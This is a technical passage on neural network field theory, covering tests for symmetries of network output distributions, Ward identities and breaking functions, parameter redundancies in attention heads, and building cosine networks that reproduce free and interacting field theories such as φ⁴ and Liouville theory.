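where A, B and C depend only on the inputs, and exchanging inputs turns one into another. Calculating a single function is therefore enough for all 10,000 combinations of output labels.

Input symmetries reduce the number of variables the kernel depends on. With symmetry under rotations and reflections, the kernel depends on two inputs x and y only through their lengths and inner product. For ten-dimensional inputs, that means three numbers instead of 20. With translation symmetry, the output has the same distribution at every input, and the kernel depends only on x − y. With both symmetries, the kernel depends only on the distance |x − y|.

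An input symmetry constrains the joint density of the outputs on a fixed finite set of inputs only if the transformation maps the set to itself. For the four corners of a square centred at the origin, the rotations and reflections that do this are the quarter turns and the reflections that preserve the square. Other rotations relate the joint density at these corners to the joint density at the rotated corners.

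A symmetry that preserves volume also limits the terms that can appear in an unknown action. For ten outputs at a single input, there are 55 possible quadratic terms and 715 possible quartic ones. Rotation symmetry allows only one of each, Σf_a² and its square. If the last-layer weights are independent and uniform, the only guaranteed symmetries are sign flips and reorderings of the outputs, which allow two quartic terms, Σf_a⁴ and Σf_a²f_b² with a ≠ b. Fitting the action at finite width therefore requires one more coupling for uniform weights than for normal weights.

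The coefficients of the allowed terms must still be determined from the correlation functions. Under translation symmetry, a quartic coupling depends only on the differences between its four inputs, but it can be non-local, as it is for Cos-net.

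## Testing for a symmetry and measuring how it is broken

When a parameter density fails the check in the absorption procedure, the failure does not show whether the symmetry is broken, or by how much. One can measure the breaking either by sampling networks and transforming their outputs, or by calculating how the parameter density changes under the transformation.

### The numerical test of 2021

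Maiti and colleagues tested rotation symmetry between the outputs of Gauss-net, for networks with D = 3 and D = 5 outputs. The output weights and biases were independent and normal, so the symmetry is exact at every width and the right answer was known in advance. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate the two- and four-point functions from sampled networks. They used 4 million network outputs for D = 3 and 1 million for D = 5, and ran ten experiments.
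2. Generate 1,000 random rotations R. Each is the exponential of a random combination of the D(D − 1)/2 antisymmetric matrices that generate rotations in a single plane, with coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Apply each rotation to every output index. The rotated two-point function is G′_ab = Σ R_ac R_bd G_cd, and the four-point function needs four factors of R.
4. Average the absolute difference |G′ − G| and compare it with √(δG² + δG′²). Here δG is the standard deviation of the entries across the ten experiments, and δG′ follows from it by error propagation.

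The measured change lay well within these error bounds. At small widths, however, its mean was clearly above zero, although the symmetry does not depend on width. Maiti and colleagues call this a computational artefact. They argue that a sample of narrow networks contains fewer parameters, so its average weight can differ from zero by chance, which makes the mean output nonzero and breaks the symmetry.

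It is an artefact, but this explanation does not account for the effect of width. With M networks, the variance of the sampled mean output is K/M, and the kernel K is the same at every width. Products of outputs, however, are noisier in narrow networks. The variance of f² is 2K² + C₄, and C₄ is proportional to 1/N. For the Gauss-net defined earlier, this variance at x = 0 is 8.5 at width 5 and 0.54 at width 1,000, so the standard error of the two-point function is four times as large in the narrower network. Because of this noise, an average of absolute values is positive even if the symmetry is exact. For normally distributed noise, that average is 0.8 standard deviations.

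The design also makes the test less sensitive than it could be. For D = 3, no rotation generated in this way exceeds √3 radians, or 99 degrees. The error formula treats G and G′ as independent, although G′ is calculated from G, so the bounds are too wide for small rotations. The 1,000 rotations add no information, because they all act on the same estimates. For three outputs, the two-point function is rotation symmetric exactly when its 3 × 3 table is a multiple of the identity matrix, which one can check directly.

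### Why a few correlators are not enough

Maiti and colleagues describe equal correlation functions as "testable necessary conditions" for a symmetry. Checking only a few of these conditions is not enough to establish the symmetry. For example, the two-point functions do not reveal the asymmetry caused by uniform last-layer weights.

Adding the four-point functions does not close the gap. Let each last-layer weight be 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its second and fourth moments are 1 and 3, as for a standard normal weight. All two- and four-point functions are then the same as with normal weights, so this ensemble would pass the 2021 test with any number of samples. But its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, standard normal hidden weights and an input of length 1,

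⟨f₁⁶⟩ − 5⟨f₁⁴f₂²⟩ = −45/N²

whereas rotation symmetry requires zero. With a single hidden unit, f₁ is exactly zero in 5/6 of the networks, but the rotated output (f₁ + f₂)/√2 is zero in only 3/4 of them.

Sampling noise can also hide an asymmetry in a correlator that the test does include. Write the two outputs as a point at distance r and angle φ in the plane. Under rotation symmetry, the average of

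r⁴ cos 4φ = f₁⁴ − 6f₁²f₂² + f₂⁴

is zero. For uniform last-layer weights in the same ReLU network, it is −3.6/N. In a wide network this quantity has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a deviation of three standard errors takes about 8.3N² networks. That is 8.3 million at width 1,000. With only one million networks, the expected deviation is about one standard error, and the test would usually find nothing.

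### Testing the whole distribution

Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, compare entire distributions instead of selected moments. Their method applies to any compact group of transformations, which includes rotations, reflections and permutations but not translations by arbitrary distances. A compact group has a uniform distribution, from which one can draw random elements. For rotations of a network's outputs, the test goes as follows:

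1. Draw M networks and record each one's outputs at k chosen inputs in a D × k table.
2. Calculate a distance T between this sample and a randomly rotated copy of it.
3. Rotate each network's table by its own uniformly random rotation and calculate T again for the resulting data set. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count how many of the 999 values are at least as large as the original T, add 1 and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

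If the ensemble is symmetric, rotating each table at random does not change the distribution of the sample, so the original T is no more likely to be extreme than the values of T from the rotated tables. The p-value is therefore valid for any number of networks and requires no assumption about the form of the noise.

Chiu and Bloem-Reddy measure the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar pairs of points are within each sample with how similar they are between the samples. The similarity function determines which differences the test can detect. With a polynomial of degree four, the test compares only moments up to the fourth order, so it would miss the three-valued weights. With a Gaussian function of the distance between points, it can detect any difference in distribution, given enough networks.

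One shortcut in their paper needs an extra condition. For two outputs at one input, the shortcut amounts to testing only whether the angle φ is uniformly distributed, but rotation symmetry also requires φ to be independent of r. For example, if φ is uniform but r is 1 for angles between 0 and 180 degrees and 2 for all others, the distribution passes the test without being rotationally symmetric.

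To test for symmetry under an input transformation, one can draw two independent sets of networks, evaluate one at the original inputs and the other at the transformed inputs, and test whether the two samples of outputs have the same distribution. Rotating the recorded outputs does not test this symmetry, because the transformation usually moves the chosen inputs to new ones. The test also works for translation by a fixed distance.

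### An identity from a total derivative

Sampling gives no reason for a broken symmetry. Ferko and colleagues derive an exact identity that traces the breaking to the parameter density. Let O be any smooth function of the parameters, such as a product of outputs, and write ∂ₐ for the derivative with respect to the parameter θₐ. By the product rule,

∂ₐ(P O) = P ∂ₐO + P (∂ₐ log P) O

The derivative ∂ₐ log P is called the score. Integrating over all parameters gives

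⟨∂ₐO⟩ = −⟨(∂ₐ log P) O⟩ + ∫ dθ ∂ₐ(P O)

The last term is the integral of a total derivative, so it depends only on the values of P O at the edge of the allowed parameter range. It vanishes if there is no edge and P O decays fast enough.

A small transformation moves every parameter setting from θ to θ + εξ(θ), where ξ is a vector that can depend on θ. Replacing O with ξₐO in the identity and summing over the parameters gives

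⟨Σ ξₐ ∂ₐO⟩ = −⟨B O⟩ + boundary term

B = Σ ξₐ ∂ₐ log P + Σ ∂ₐξₐ

The left-hand side is the rate at which the average of O changes under the transformation. Halverson calls this equation the master identity, and B is the breaking function. The first sum in B, the score part, measures how P changes along the direction of motion. The second, the Jacobian part, measures how much the motion stretches parameter volume. Together they give the small-transformation version of the third step of the absorption procedure, where moving all parameter settings along ξ multiplies the density at θ by 1 − εB. The boundary term is the integral, over the edge of the parameter range, of P O times the outward component of ξ.

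Suppose now that moving the parameters along ξ changes the output by δf. Taking O to be a product of two outputs gives

⟨δf(x) f(y)⟩ + ⟨f(x) δf(y)⟩ = −⟨B f(x) f(y)⟩ + boundary term

and longer products work the same way. Physicists call such relations Schwinger–Dyson equations, and Ward identities when the transformation is a symmetry. These hold at any width and need no action or Gaussian limit. They do need a differentiable density, so they do not apply to output weights of +1 or −1.

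If the boundary term vanishes, setting O = 1 gives ⟨B⟩ = 0, which is a quick check on a calculation of B. The average of O then changes at a rate of at most √⟨B²⟩ times the standard deviation of O. A small B therefore guarantees that the symmetry is nearly exact, though the symmetry is not necessarily badly broken when B is large.

### Rotations and the boundary term

Rotate the input of a multilayer perceptron by a small angle, so that x becomes x + εωx with an antisymmetric matrix ω. Let W_mj be the weight from input j to unit m in the first layer. Absorbing the rotation moves W_mj in the direction Σₖ W_mk ω_kj. The Jacobian part is the number of units times the trace of ω, which is zero. For independent normal weights with variance σ², the score part is

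−(1/σ²) Σ W_mj W_mk ω_kj = 0

because W_mj W_mk is unchanged when j and k trade places, while ω_kj changes sign. So B is zero for every parameter setting and the symmetry is exact.

If the weights from two inputs have variances 1 and 4 instead, a counterclockwise rotation gives B = −¾ Σ w₁w₂, where the sum is over hidden units. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases and with C_w = 1, the output variance is ½(x₁² + 4x₂²), which changes under the rotation at the rate 3x₁x₂. Averaging −B f² over the parameters gives ¾ × ½ × 8x₁x₂ = 3x₁x₂, in agreement with the identity.

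For some transformations, neither part of B vanishes. Multiplying the output by 1 + ε corresponds to changing each output weight v by εv. If there are N normal output weights of variance C_w and no output bias, the Jacobian part is N and the score part is −Σv²/C_w. Their sum has mean zero, but −⟨B f²⟩ = 2⟨f²⟩, which is the rate at which the output variance grows with ε.

The boundary term is easy to forget, and forgetting it can make a broken symmetry look exact. Return to last-layer weights that are uniform between −√3 and √3, and rotate two outputs into each other. The density is constant inside the allowed range, so its score is zero, and a rotation does not stretch volume. B is therefore zero at every allowed setting, yet the symmetry is broken. For O = f₁³f₂ the identity reads

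⟨f₁⁴⟩ − 3⟨f₁²f₂²⟩ = boundary term

In the ReLU network of the previous section, the left-hand side is −1.8/N. All of it comes from the boundary term, because the rotation moves weights across the edges of the square.

Ferko and colleagues have to keep the boundary term for a similar reason when they rescale the inputs of a wide cosine network. The network's frequencies are distributed uniformly in a four-dimensional ball, and the boundary is the ball's surface. For the four-point function, the term with B contributes (8 − 4N)⟨O⟩, and the boundary contributes (4N − 4)⟨O⟩ plus a term with derivatives of the four-point function. The parts proportional to N cancel, so omitting the boundary term would leave an error that grows with the width N.

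### Why ordinary biases cannot be translation invariant

A translation in the direction c moves the bias of unit m in the direction w_m·c, where w_m is the unit's weight vector. This motion does not depend on the biases, so the Jacobian part is zero. For normal biases with variance s²,

B = −(1/s²) Σ (w_m·c) b_m

which is generally not zero. For biases that are independent of the weights, requiring B = 0 leads back to the constant density that the previous section ruled out.

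The obstruction also applies when the distribution has no density or the bias depends on the weights. Suppose that, for given weights with w·c ≠ 0, the bias b had the same distribution as b + w·c. Repeating the shift would then give b the same distribution as b + n(w·c) for every whole number n. Some bounded interval contains b with probability above ½, so it would have to contain b + n(w·c) with that same probability for every n. This is a contradiction, because the probability that b + n(w·c) lies in the interval tends to zero as n grows.

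Chiu and Bloem-Reddy state that, outside of ill-behaved cases, only a compact group can leave a probability distribution invariant. A phase on a circle is an exception because infinitely many translations, those by multiples of 2π/w in one dimension, return it to its starting value.

This argument concerns only the parameters, so the functions could still be symmetric. For most nonlinearities, the output variance rules this out, because translation symmetry would require the mean square of a hidden unit to be the same at every input. If σ(z)² approaches a limit as |z| grows, the mean square approaches the same limit far from the origin, so it would have to equal that limit everywhere. For tanh the limit is 1, but tanh² is always less than 1. For a bell-shaped nonlinearity the limit is zero, but the mean square is positive. The mean square of a ReLU unit grows without bound, so it can't be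 constant either. The square of a cosine has no limit, so a cosine network's functions can be much more symmetric than its parameters.

### One neuron with a normal phase

Let f(x) = a cos(wx + b), with a and w standard normal and b normal with mean zero and variance s². The product of two cosines is half the sum of the cosines of the difference and the sum of their arguments. Averaging over the parameters therefore gives

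G₂(x, y) = ½ exp(−(x − y)²/2) + ½ exp(−(x + y)²/2 − 2s²)

The first part depends only on x − y, and the second breaks translation symmetry. For s = 1, the second part equals 0.068 at x = y = 0, so the variance is 0.568 at the origin and approaches 0.5 far away. For s = 3, the second part is at most 7.6 × 10⁻⁹.

The breaking function for a translation is B = −wb/s², and there is no boundary term. To check the identity, differentiate G₂ with respect to both inputs and add. The first part drops out, which leaves

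−(x + y) exp(−(x + y)²/2 − 2s²)

The other side is ⟨wb f(x)f(y)⟩/s². Only the cosine of w(x + y) + 2b contributes, and the average splits into two factors:

⟨wb f(x)f(y)⟩/s² = −(1/2s²) ⟨w sin(w(x + y))⟩ ⟨b sin 2b⟩

The factors are (x + y) exp(−(x + y)²/2) and 2s² exp(−2s²), so the two sides agree. At x = y = ½ and s = 1, both sides equal −0.082. An estimate of the right-hand side from 10,000 sampled neurons has a standard error of 0.011, small enough for the breaking to be clear.

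Both sides are zero at x = y = 0, even though the symmetry-breaking part of G₂ is largest there. The variance is largest at the origin, so a small translation does not change it to first order. A derivative that vanishes at one pair of inputs is therefore not evidence of a symmetry.

The symmetry stays broken even at infinite width, because the sum of N such neurons, divided by √N, has the same two-point function as a single neuron. The asymmetry from the uniform last-layer weights, by contrast, shrinks as 1/N.

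### Parameter redundancies

All the transformations so far change a network's function. A parameter redundancy changes only the parameters. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collect the known cases, which include the first four in this table:

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the function the same | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| N hidden units | reorder the units with their weights | N! |
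| N ReLU units | multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c | N positive numbers |
| N tanh units | flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias | 2ᴺ |
| Queries and keys of dimension d | multiply the query matrix by an invertible matrix A and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of A | d² numbers |
| The same, with rotary position encoding | rotate and rescale within each of d/2 planes | d numbers |

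Rotating the query and key weights of an attention head together is the case in which A is a rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) examines how these redundancies depend on the way a transformer encodes token order. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector to each token, so the redundancies stay the same. Rotary encoding inserts a rotation between query and key that depends on the distance between the tokens. A joint change to the query and key matrices then cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations.

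For d = 64, rotary encoding reduces the dimension of the redundancy from 4,096 to 64. If only rotations are allowed, the dimension falls from 2,016 to 32, because one angle remains free in each plane, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds. With rotary encoding and independent normal weights of equal variance, any other joint rotation changes the network but not the probability density of its weights. Tran and colleagues also prove that, apart from exceptional parameter values, multi-head attention has no redundancies beyond those of the individual heads and the reordering of heads. Each head has a second redundancy, between its value and output matrices, which rotary encoding does not affect.

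It is easy to see why redundancies do not constrain the correlation functions. If θ′ gives the same function as θ, then

⟨f_θ′(x₁) … f_θ′(xₙ)⟩ = ⟨f_θ(x₁) … f_θ(xₙ)⟩

for every parameter density, because the products are equal network by network. An equation that holds for every density cannot distinguish one ensemble from another. By contrast, the corresponding equation for an input rotation holds only for suitable densities.

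The breaking function of a redundancy need not be zero. Take a single ReLU unit, f(x) = v max(ux, 0), with u and v standard normal. Increasing u and decreasing v by the same small factor leaves f unchanged. The Jacobian part is 1 − 1 = 0 and the score part gives B = v² − u². But for positive x

⟨B f(x)²⟩ = ½x² (⟨v⁴⟩⟨u²⟩ − ⟨u⁴⟩⟨v²⟩) = ½x² (3 − 3) = 0

Redundancies can still matter during training. For example, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) derives conserved angular momenta in parameter space from the rotations in each attention head.

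### Averaging over the parameters of one function

Outputs cannot reveal which of several equivalent parameter settings produced them. Ferko and colleagues therefore average B over all settings that give the same function f, weighting each by its probability:

B_eff[f] = ∫ dθ P(θ) B(θ) δ[f − f_θ] / ∫ dθ P(θ) δ[f − f_θ]

B_eff is the conditional average of B given the function. For any O that depends on θ only through the network's function, ⟨B O⟩ = ⟨B_eff O⟩. So if the boundary term vanishes, B = 0 is sufficient for a symmetry, while B_eff = 0 is both necessary and sufficient. If each function comes from only one parameter setting, B and B_eff are equal.

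For a redundancy, B_eff is zero whenever the boundary term vanishes. The product PB measures how much probability flows out of each small region of parameter space. A redundancy moves parameters only among settings that give the same function, so the probability that leaves one of these settings arrives at another, and the total outflow over all of them is zero.

A small attention head shows the cancellation. Let the tokens be single numbers and the queries and keys two-dimensional, so that the scores depend on the query weights q and key weights k only through m = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. Suppose that q₁ and q₂ are normal with mean zero and variances 1 and 4, and that k₁ and k₂ are normal with mean 1 and variance 1, all independent. A joint rotation then has the breaking function

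B = ¾q₁q₂ + k₁ − k₂

which is nonzero for almost every network. In ⟨B m²⟩, the query term contributes 6 and the key terms contribute −6. The same cancellation occurs for any other function of m, even though neither density is rotation symmetric.

Averaging also explains why a wide normal phase makes the single cosine neuron so nearly symmetric. Adding π to b and flipping the sign of a leaves the function a cos(wx + b) unchanged, so the function fixes the phase only up to multiples of π. Let q(β) be the density of b after wrapping the real line around a circle of circumference π. The average of B over equivalent settings is then

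B_eff = w q′(β)/q(β) ≈ −4w exp(−2s²) sin 2β

where the approximation is good for s of 1 or more. At s = 1 the root-mean-square values of B and B_eff are 1 and 0.39. At s = 3 they are 0.33 and 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. The normal distribution is still far from uniform on the real line, but after wrapping it is almost exactly uniform on the circle, and the neuron's function depends only on the wrapped phase.

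## Choosing parameters to produce a wanted distribution over functions

Choosing parameters to produce a wanted distribution over functions reverses the earlier calculations, which derived the distribution from a given network. The task is to find an architecture and a parameter density that produce the wanted distribution. A wanted kernel is usually easy to obtain. A wanted interaction is easy to write into the parameter density, but the resulting density is hard to sample from. A network with finitely many units can also often only approximate the target.

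### Shaping the frequencies of cosine units

Take a network with one hidden layer of cosines,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ vᵢ F(wᵢ) cos(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where the output weights v have mean zero and variance 1, the phases b are uniform between −π and π, and the frequencies w have a density q. Because the phase is uniform, the kernel depends only on r = x − y:

K(r) = ½ ∫ q(w) F(w)² cos(w·r) dw

The Fourier transform of the kernel, K̃(p), is the power spectrum. It measures how much of the variance comes from each frequency. With the convention K(r) = ∫ K̃(p) cos(p·r) dp/(2π)^d for d-dimensional inputs, and with q and F unchanged when w changes sign,

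K̃(p) = ½ (2π)^d q(p) F(p)²

To produce a wanted kernel, one calculates its spectrum and chooses any q and F that satisfy this equation. The simplest choice is a constant F with F² = 2K(0), which makes q proportional to the spectrum.

The recipe fails if a kernel's spectrum is negative anywhere, because neither the probability density q nor F² can be negative. However, no random function has such a kernel. Bochner's theorem states that a continuous function of x − y is a kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a finite, non-negative measure. Cosine networks can therefore produce every continuous translation-invariant kernel, as Harvey (2026) points out in *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer*. For one-dimensional inputs, max(1 − |r|, 0) is a valid kernel, but max(1 − r², 0) is not, because its transform at p = 2π is −1/π².

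### The network with spectrum 1/(p² + m²)

This is the spectrum of a free scalar field of mass m, the simplest field in physics. In one dimension its kernel is e^(−m|r|)/(2m). Normalizing the spectrum gives the Cauchy density q(w) = m/(π(w² + m²)), and F² = 2K(0) = 1/m. A program can draw w as m tan(π(U − ½)), with U uniform between 0 and 1, and return

f(x) = (1/√(mN)) Σ vᵢ cos(wᵢx + bᵢ)

For m = 1 the variance is ½ at every input, and outputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.37, at any width.

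In two or more dimensions, the spectrum 1/(p² + m²) has an infinite integral, so no probability density is proportional to it and the variance at a point would be infinite. One must therefore discard frequencies above a cutoff Λ. *Building Quantum Field Theories Out of Neurons* draws w uniformly from a ball of radius Λ and sets F(w) = 1/√(|w|² + m²). In two dimensions, multiplying the output by Λ/√(2π) gives a spectrum of exactly 1/(p² + m²) up to Λ and zero beyond. The paper describes the distribution as uniform on a sphere, but the frequencies must fill the ball, because every unit would have the same wavelength if they all lay on its surface.

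The variance depends on the cutoff Λ. In two dimensions it is (1/4π) ln(1 + Λ²/m²), which is 0.37 for Λ = 10m, 0.73 for 100m and 1.10 for 1,000m. In three dimensions it grows in proportion to Λ. But the kernel between two separate points hardly changes once Λ is much larger than the inverse of the distance between them.

Fields with several components can require the weights within each unit to be dependent. Ferko, Hackett and Halverson (2026), in *Gauge Fields in Neural Network Field Theory*, built a cosine network with four outputs that reproduces the free electromagnetic field in four dimensions. The field's spectrum depends on the angle between the field's direction and the frequency vector w. They therefore drew each unit's w first, with a density proportional to 1/|w|² inside the ball, and then drew its four output weights with one variance along w and another perpendicular to it. The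 units remain independent of each other, so the infinite-width limit is still Gaussian.

The program samples this network directly, without a grid of points or a Markov chain. With 80,000 networks of width 32, the measured two-point function was within 1.5 standard errors of the exact one at every distance plotted. The error of the Gaussian approximation also follows from the parameter distribution. For one component of the field strength, the kurtosis of a single unit is 3 × (3/2) × (4/3) × (4/3) = 8. The factors come, in order, from the normal output weights, the phase, and the length and direction of w. The excess kurtosis at width N is therefore (8 − 3)/N = 5/N. At width 16 this is 0.3125, and the simulation gave 0.313 ± 0.008.

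### Dividing the spectrum between frequencies and amplitudes

The spectrum fixes only the product qF². For the free scalar field, the two ways of dividing it that Zhang simulated belong to the family

q(p) ∝ (p² + m²)^(−α−1) and F(p)² ∝ (p² + m²)^α

up to the cutoff. Uniform frequencies correspond to α = −1 and equal amplitudes, which had by far the smaller excess kurtosis, to α = 0.

To see why α = 0 is best, let Ω_α be the integral of (p² + m²)^(−α−1) over all frequencies, including the cutoff and the factor 1/(2π)^d. Finite width adds to the sampling noise of the two-point function. Relative to the noise at infinite width, this addition is

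Ω_α Ω_(−α) / (2N Ω₀²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Ω_α Ω_(−α) is at least Ω₀², with equality at α = 0. Zhang proves the corresponding result for higher correlation functions. For two-dimensional inputs and a smooth cutoff at 100m, the ratio Ω₁Ω₋₁/Ω₀² is about 230, so a network with uniform frequencies needs about 230 times the width to reduce this part of the noise to the same level as at α = 0.

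Drawing the better frequencies is no harder. With a sharp cutoff in two dimensions, their direction is uniform and their length is

|w| = m √[(1 + Λ²/m²)^U − 1]

with U uniform between 0 and 1.

Changing α or the width does not remove the noise that remains at infinite width. The kernel falls roughly as e^(−mr) with distance r, but the standard deviation of f(x)f(y) stays close to the variance of one output. In two dimensions with Λ = 100m, measuring the kernel to 10% precision takes about 12,000 networks at a distance of 1/m and 160 million at 5/m. According to Zhang, lattice field simulations have the same problem.

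### Adding an interaction through the parameter density

Suppose the wanted distribution is that of an existing network multiplied by exp(−∫V(f(x)) dx), where V penalizes some output values more than others. This factor depends on the parameters only through the function f_θ, so Demirtas and colleagues keep the architecture and multiply the parameter density instead:

P_V(θ) = (1/Z) P(θ) exp(−∫V(f_θ(x)) dx)

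where Z makes the total probability one. The reason is the definition of the pushforward. The new probability of a set of functions is the integral of P_V over the parameter settings that produce them, and settings that give the same function receive the same factor. The step is exact at any width. If the original network is not quite Gaussian, however, its non-Gaussianity remains alongside the new interaction.

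For example, let f(x) = wx be a random line whose slope w is standard normal, and let V(f) = ½f⁴ on the interval from 0 to 1. The integral of V over this interval is w⁴/10, so the new density of the slope is proportional to exp(−w²/2 − w⁴/10). The variance of the slope falls from 1 to 0.616 and its kurtosis from 3 to 2.54. The functions are still straight lines, because reweighting the density cannot produce functions that the architecture cannot represent.

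Demirtas and colleagues start from the free scalar network and take V(f) = λf⁴/4!, which gives φ⁴ theory, the standard first example of an interacting field theory. The factor that V contributes to the parameter density makes the parameters of different units depend on each other, so the interaction survives at infinite width. The architecture already supplies the quadratic part of the action, so that part is not used in the calculation, and the paper's sign error in it (∇² + m² instead of −∇² + m²) does not affect the result.

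A calculation of this kind needs three safeguards:

1. A cutoff Λ on the frequencies. In two or more dimensions f⁴ would otherwise have an infinite average at every point.
2. A bounded region for the integral. Over all space, ∫f⁴ is infinite for almost every cosine network, so exp(−∫V) would be zero.
3. A V that keeps Z finite. With normal output weights, a negative λ makes Z infinite.

Changing the cutoff Λ also changes the result. To first order, the interaction raises m² by ½λK(0). In two dimensions with λ = m², the increase is 0.18m² for Λ = 10m and 0.55m² for Λ = 1,000m. Keeping the correlation functions fixed therefore requires readjusting the coefficients in V whenever Λ changes.

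### The cost of sampling an interaction

The simplest way to sample P_V is to draw networks from the original density and give each one the weight W = exp(−∫V). If the weights are very unequal, a few networks dominate the average. The effective sample size for M draws is about M⟨W⟩²/⟨W²⟩.

For the random lines, 93% of the draws are effective. For a hundred independent copies of the line, that fraction is raised to the hundredth power, which gives 0.04%, and for a thousand copies it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. A field in a large region behaves like many nearly independent patches, so the number of draws this method needs grows exponentially with the volume.

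The alternative is a Markov chain that changes a few parameters at a time and accepts or rejects each change according to P_V. This avoids the extreme weights, but each step requires a new estimate of ∫V, and the chain no longer produces independent networks, which were the main attraction of describing a field by a network. Demirtas and colleagues acknowledge that their φ⁴ network may not be easy to sample.

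Finite width also causes an error that grows with volume. Sen and Vaidya found that at special combinations of frequencies, the 1/N errors of the φ⁴ network are multiplied by the volume of the region. Zhang showed that the terms proportional to volume in the first-order correction to the two-point function cancel only for α = 0.

The cancellation has a simple explanation. If the cosines in one network have amplitudes c₁ to c_N, the average of f⁴ over a large region is

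¾(Σcᵢ²)² − ⅜Σcᵢ⁴

unless the frequencies happen to match in special ways. With equal amplitudes, this number is the same for every network and drops out when P_V is normalized. With unequal amplitudes, the factor exp(−∫V) favours networks with small total amplitude, and it does so more strongly as the region grows.

The output weights must therefore have a fixed size too. Zhang's calculation uses fixed-size weights, but the weights in the original construction are normally distributed. With normal weights and α = 0, the first-order effect lowers the variance by a fraction ½λ × volume × K(0)²/N. In two dimensions, this is 2.7% for λ = m², an area of 100/m², Λ = 100m and N = 1,000. Setting every output weight to 1 removes this reduction, because the random phase already gives each cosine a random sign.

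### Fitting weight priors to a Gaussian process

Bayesian statisticians sometimes have beliefs about functions, such as a typical length scale, but need a prior over weights. Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud (2017), in *Mapping Gaussian Process Priors to Bayesian Neural Networks*, express the beliefs as a Gaussian process and adjust the weight prior until the network's outputs at finitely many inputs resemble it. They minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log p_net(y) − log p_GP(y) over the network's outputs y, where p_net and p_GP are the densities of y under the network and the Gaussian process. There is a formula for p_GP, but p_net is generally unknown and has to be approximated.

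In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2022) avoid this density by minimizing a Wasserstein distance, which requires only samples. They draw functions from both distributions and train an auxiliary network, with bounded slope, so that its average outputs on the two sets of samples differ as much as possible. They then adjust the weight prior to reduce the difference, and repeat. In tests on regression, classification and image recognition, with Markov chain sampling of the posterior, networks with the fitted priors predicted consistently better than networks with standard normal priors.

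Adjusting the weight prior cannot make up for an unsuitable activation. Consider one hidden layer of ReLU units with one-dimensional inputs and independent weights and biases, each symmetric about zero, and let V(x) be the output variance at x. Comparing the units at 1 and −1 gives

⟨(f(1) − f(−1))²⟩ ≤ 4[V(1) − V(0)]

If the network matches a target with constant variance, f(1) and f(−1) are always equal. Even if the output variance is allowed to rise by 10% between inputs 0 and 1, the outputs at −1 and 1 must have a correlation of at least 0.82, whereas the target kernel exp(−r²/2) requires 0.14.

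In *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) fit the activation function as well as the prior. For wide networks, they use the formula for the Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, which removes the need for an auxiliary network. Their trainable periodic activations make the kernel translation invariant by construction. In their experiments, the method matched or outperformed earlier methods.

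### The universality theorem

Whether every random function has a network description depends on what counts as a network. Ferko and Halverson (2025), in *Quantum Mechanics and Neural Networks*, gave a positive answer for functions of one variable on an interval, provided that the two-point function is finite and continuous. Such a function has the Karhunen–Loève expansion

f(t) = ⟨f(t)⟩ + Σ θₖeₖ(t)

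where the fixed functions eₖ are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and the random coefficients θₖ are uncorrelated, with the eigenvalues as variances. One can treat the eₖ as hidden units and the θₖ as output weights.

Fields in two or more dimensions need a different argument because a typical draw is a tempered distribution rather than an ordinary function. A tempered distribution is an object like the Dirac delta that has no value at a point but has an average against any smooth, rapidly decaying function. In January 2026, Ferko and colleagues proved that every probability distribution over tempered distributions has a network description with countably many parameters.

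The proof uses the Borel isomorphism theorem, which guarantees a one-to-one map ψ between the space of tempered distributions and the space of infinite sequences of real numbers. Both ψ and its inverse preserve measurable sets, the sets that can be assigned probabilities. The architecture is the inverse of ψ, and the parameter density is the distribution of ψ(f) when f is drawn from the target.

This result does not give a usable architecture, for two reasons. First, the proof shows that ψ exists without constructing it, and ψ need not be continuous, so rounding a parameter could produce a completely different field. Second, the parameter density is defined through the target, so drawing parameters is no easier than drawing the field. Ferko and colleagues note that there is an explicit map, which represents a field by its coefficients in a fixed basis. This solves only the first problem,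 because the joint distribution of the coefficients is still unknown in general for an interacting field.

### The test on Liouville theory

The same paper tests an explicit network on Liouville theory, a two-dimensional field with the exponential interaction μe^(2bφ). This theory is a good test because the three-point function of the exponentials e^(2αφ) has an exact expression, the DOZZ formula. On a sphere, the network is

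φ = c + Σ a_ℓm Y_ℓm

where the Y_ℓm are spherical harmonics, the waves that fit on a sphere, with ℓ from 1 to 30. Together with the constant c, this makes 961 parameters. The coefficients a are independent and normal with variance 4π/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)), as for a free field.

Given the coefficients, the interaction term depends only on c. It equals e^(2bc) times a number M that one can calculate by summing over a grid on the sphere. The program draws e^(2bc) from an exponential distribution with rate M and corrects for the remaining factors, so it needs no Markov chain for the interaction. This method relies on the interaction's exponential form and does not work for φ⁴ theory.

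With ten runs of 50,000 draws for each point, the simulation agreed with the DOZZ formula to within a few percent, and the exact curves lay within the error bars. This agreement is in how the three-point function varies with the exponents α. Ferko and colleagues fitted its overall size because the cutoffs change the effective value of μ. In a second set of tests, some with exponents near the largest values the theory allows, the errors were larger and several exact values fell outside the error bars.

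The program also had to search for the rare draws that contribute most. With ℓ up to 30, the free part of the field has variance 7.0 at a point. The exponential of the field, divided by its mean, then has a variance of about 1,100, so 10% precision takes 112,000 ordinary draws. With ℓ up to 300, the same precision takes 11 million. Harvey objects that validating the search for rare draws relied on agreement with the known formula. For a theory without such a formula, one could not tell from the simulation how accurate it was.

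### What a fixed set of units cannot reproduce

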